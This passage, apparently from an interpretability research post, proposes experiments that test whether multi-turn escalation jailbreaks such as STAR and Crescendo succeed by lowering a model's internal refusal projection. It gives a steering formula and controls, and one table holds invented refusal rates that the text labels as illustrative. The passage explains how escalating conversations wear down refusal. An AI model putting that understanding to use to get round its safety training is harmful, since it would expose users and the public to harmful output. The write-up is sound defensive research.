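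In the same paper, the researcher also tested a version of the model with no safety training. Blocking the early part of the reply from attending to the forced opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% of replies. Since this model had no safety training to suppress, the opening must have worked largely by making a matching continuation more likely. A conversation full of helpful replies could have the same effect, in which case a falling refusal projection might be only a by-product.

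Steering towards refusal has had side effects and mixed results in other studies too. *PatchBench* (2026) applies it to every prompt as a comparison method, and finds that high refusal rates on harmful prompts come with noticeably worse performance on benign ones. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports partial replications of a steering result on four more models. With steering, Gemma, for instance, refused only about 34% of jailbreaks. An escalation experiment that failed to restore refusal on one model would therefore not settle whether the drift causes compliance in others.

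### The missing experiment

The closest existing test is the one in which Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals, but their prompts were single role-play messages. For an escalation attack, researchers could start with a successful conversation and send the same harmful goal to the model as a direct request. They would measure the refusal projection in both cases, at the same layer and at the turn-end token, and then change the hidden state at the last turn of the attack:

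$$h' = h + (p_{\text{direct}} - p_{\text{last}})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $p_{\text{direct}}$ and $p_{\text{last}}$ are the two projections, and $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The new state has the same projection as the direct request, and its components orthogonal to $\hat{r}$ don't change. With Li and colleagues' STAR figures, the amount to add would be 2.35 − (−0.0081), or about 2.36. Those figures come from the final layer, but intervening at an earlier layer would be better because the change could still affect later layers.

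The same procedure would work for harmfulness, using the harmfulness direction at the instruction-end token. The best position to intervene isn't certain. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that the model constructs refusal most actively just after a key part of the request, and compares interventions there with interventions at the final input token.

Researchers would then let the model reply and count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text separately. They would repeat the test with many random directions of the same length, and with a matched benign conversation. These invented refusal rates show why both controls matter:

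| Conversation | No change | Random directions | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5% | 12% | 60% |
| Matched benign, if the effect is selective | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| Matched benign, if it isn't | 2% | 4% | 52% |

In the attack, the refusal direction adds 48 percentage points more than random directions do. If it adds only 11 points in the benign conversation, the model is responding to something that distinguishes the attack. If it also adds 48 points there, the experiment shows only that adding the refusal direction makes the model refuse harmless requests too, which Arditi and colleagues had already found.

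The reverse test would be just as useful. Researchers would lower the projection of a direct request to the level reached at the end of the attack and see whether the model complied. This would test whether the fall is enough to cause compliance without the conversation, whereas restoring the projection tests whether the fall is necessary for the attack to work.

The views make different predictions:

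| View | Restoring harmfulness | Restoring refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation keeps the model in a benign region | Refusals return | Refusals return |
| Harmfulness stays readable while refusal separates from it | Little change, because harmfulness is already high | Refusals return |
| Refusal falls at the start and stays low | No prediction | Refusals return, and turn 1 needs nearly as large a change as the last turn |
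| The drift is only a by-product | No more refusals than with random directions | No more refusals than with random directions |

Restoring harmfulness is the better test for distinguishing the benign-region view from Husieva and Alvarez's view. If the model represents the attack and the benign control conversation alike, adding harmfulness should make it refuse both, so refusing both wouldn't count against the benign-region view. The reverse test, lowering the harmfulness projection of a direct request, would help because under the benign-region view the model should comply once the projection is low enough.

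The result could also depend on whether researchers use the single-turn harmfulness direction or one fitted to conversations. They would need to try both and report how far each projection had fallen before they restored it.

Restoring the projection only at turn 1 would test the view that refusal falls at the start. If the early fall lets a STAR attack succeed, the model should then refuse at that turn. Keeping that refusal in the history should also make later turns less likely to succeed, since Li and colleagues found that inserted refusals reduced compliance. A Crescendo attack would need a different test, because its opening question is harmless and refusing it would be a mistake.

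If neither direction restored refusals, the drift might be a by-product, but the chosen direction might also have stopped working that late in the conversation. Researchers could check this by asking an unrelated harmless question after the same history and adding the refusal direction there. If the model refused, the direction would still be working. They could also add the whole average difference between refusing and complying states, as in the forced-opening study, in case refusal depends on many directions.
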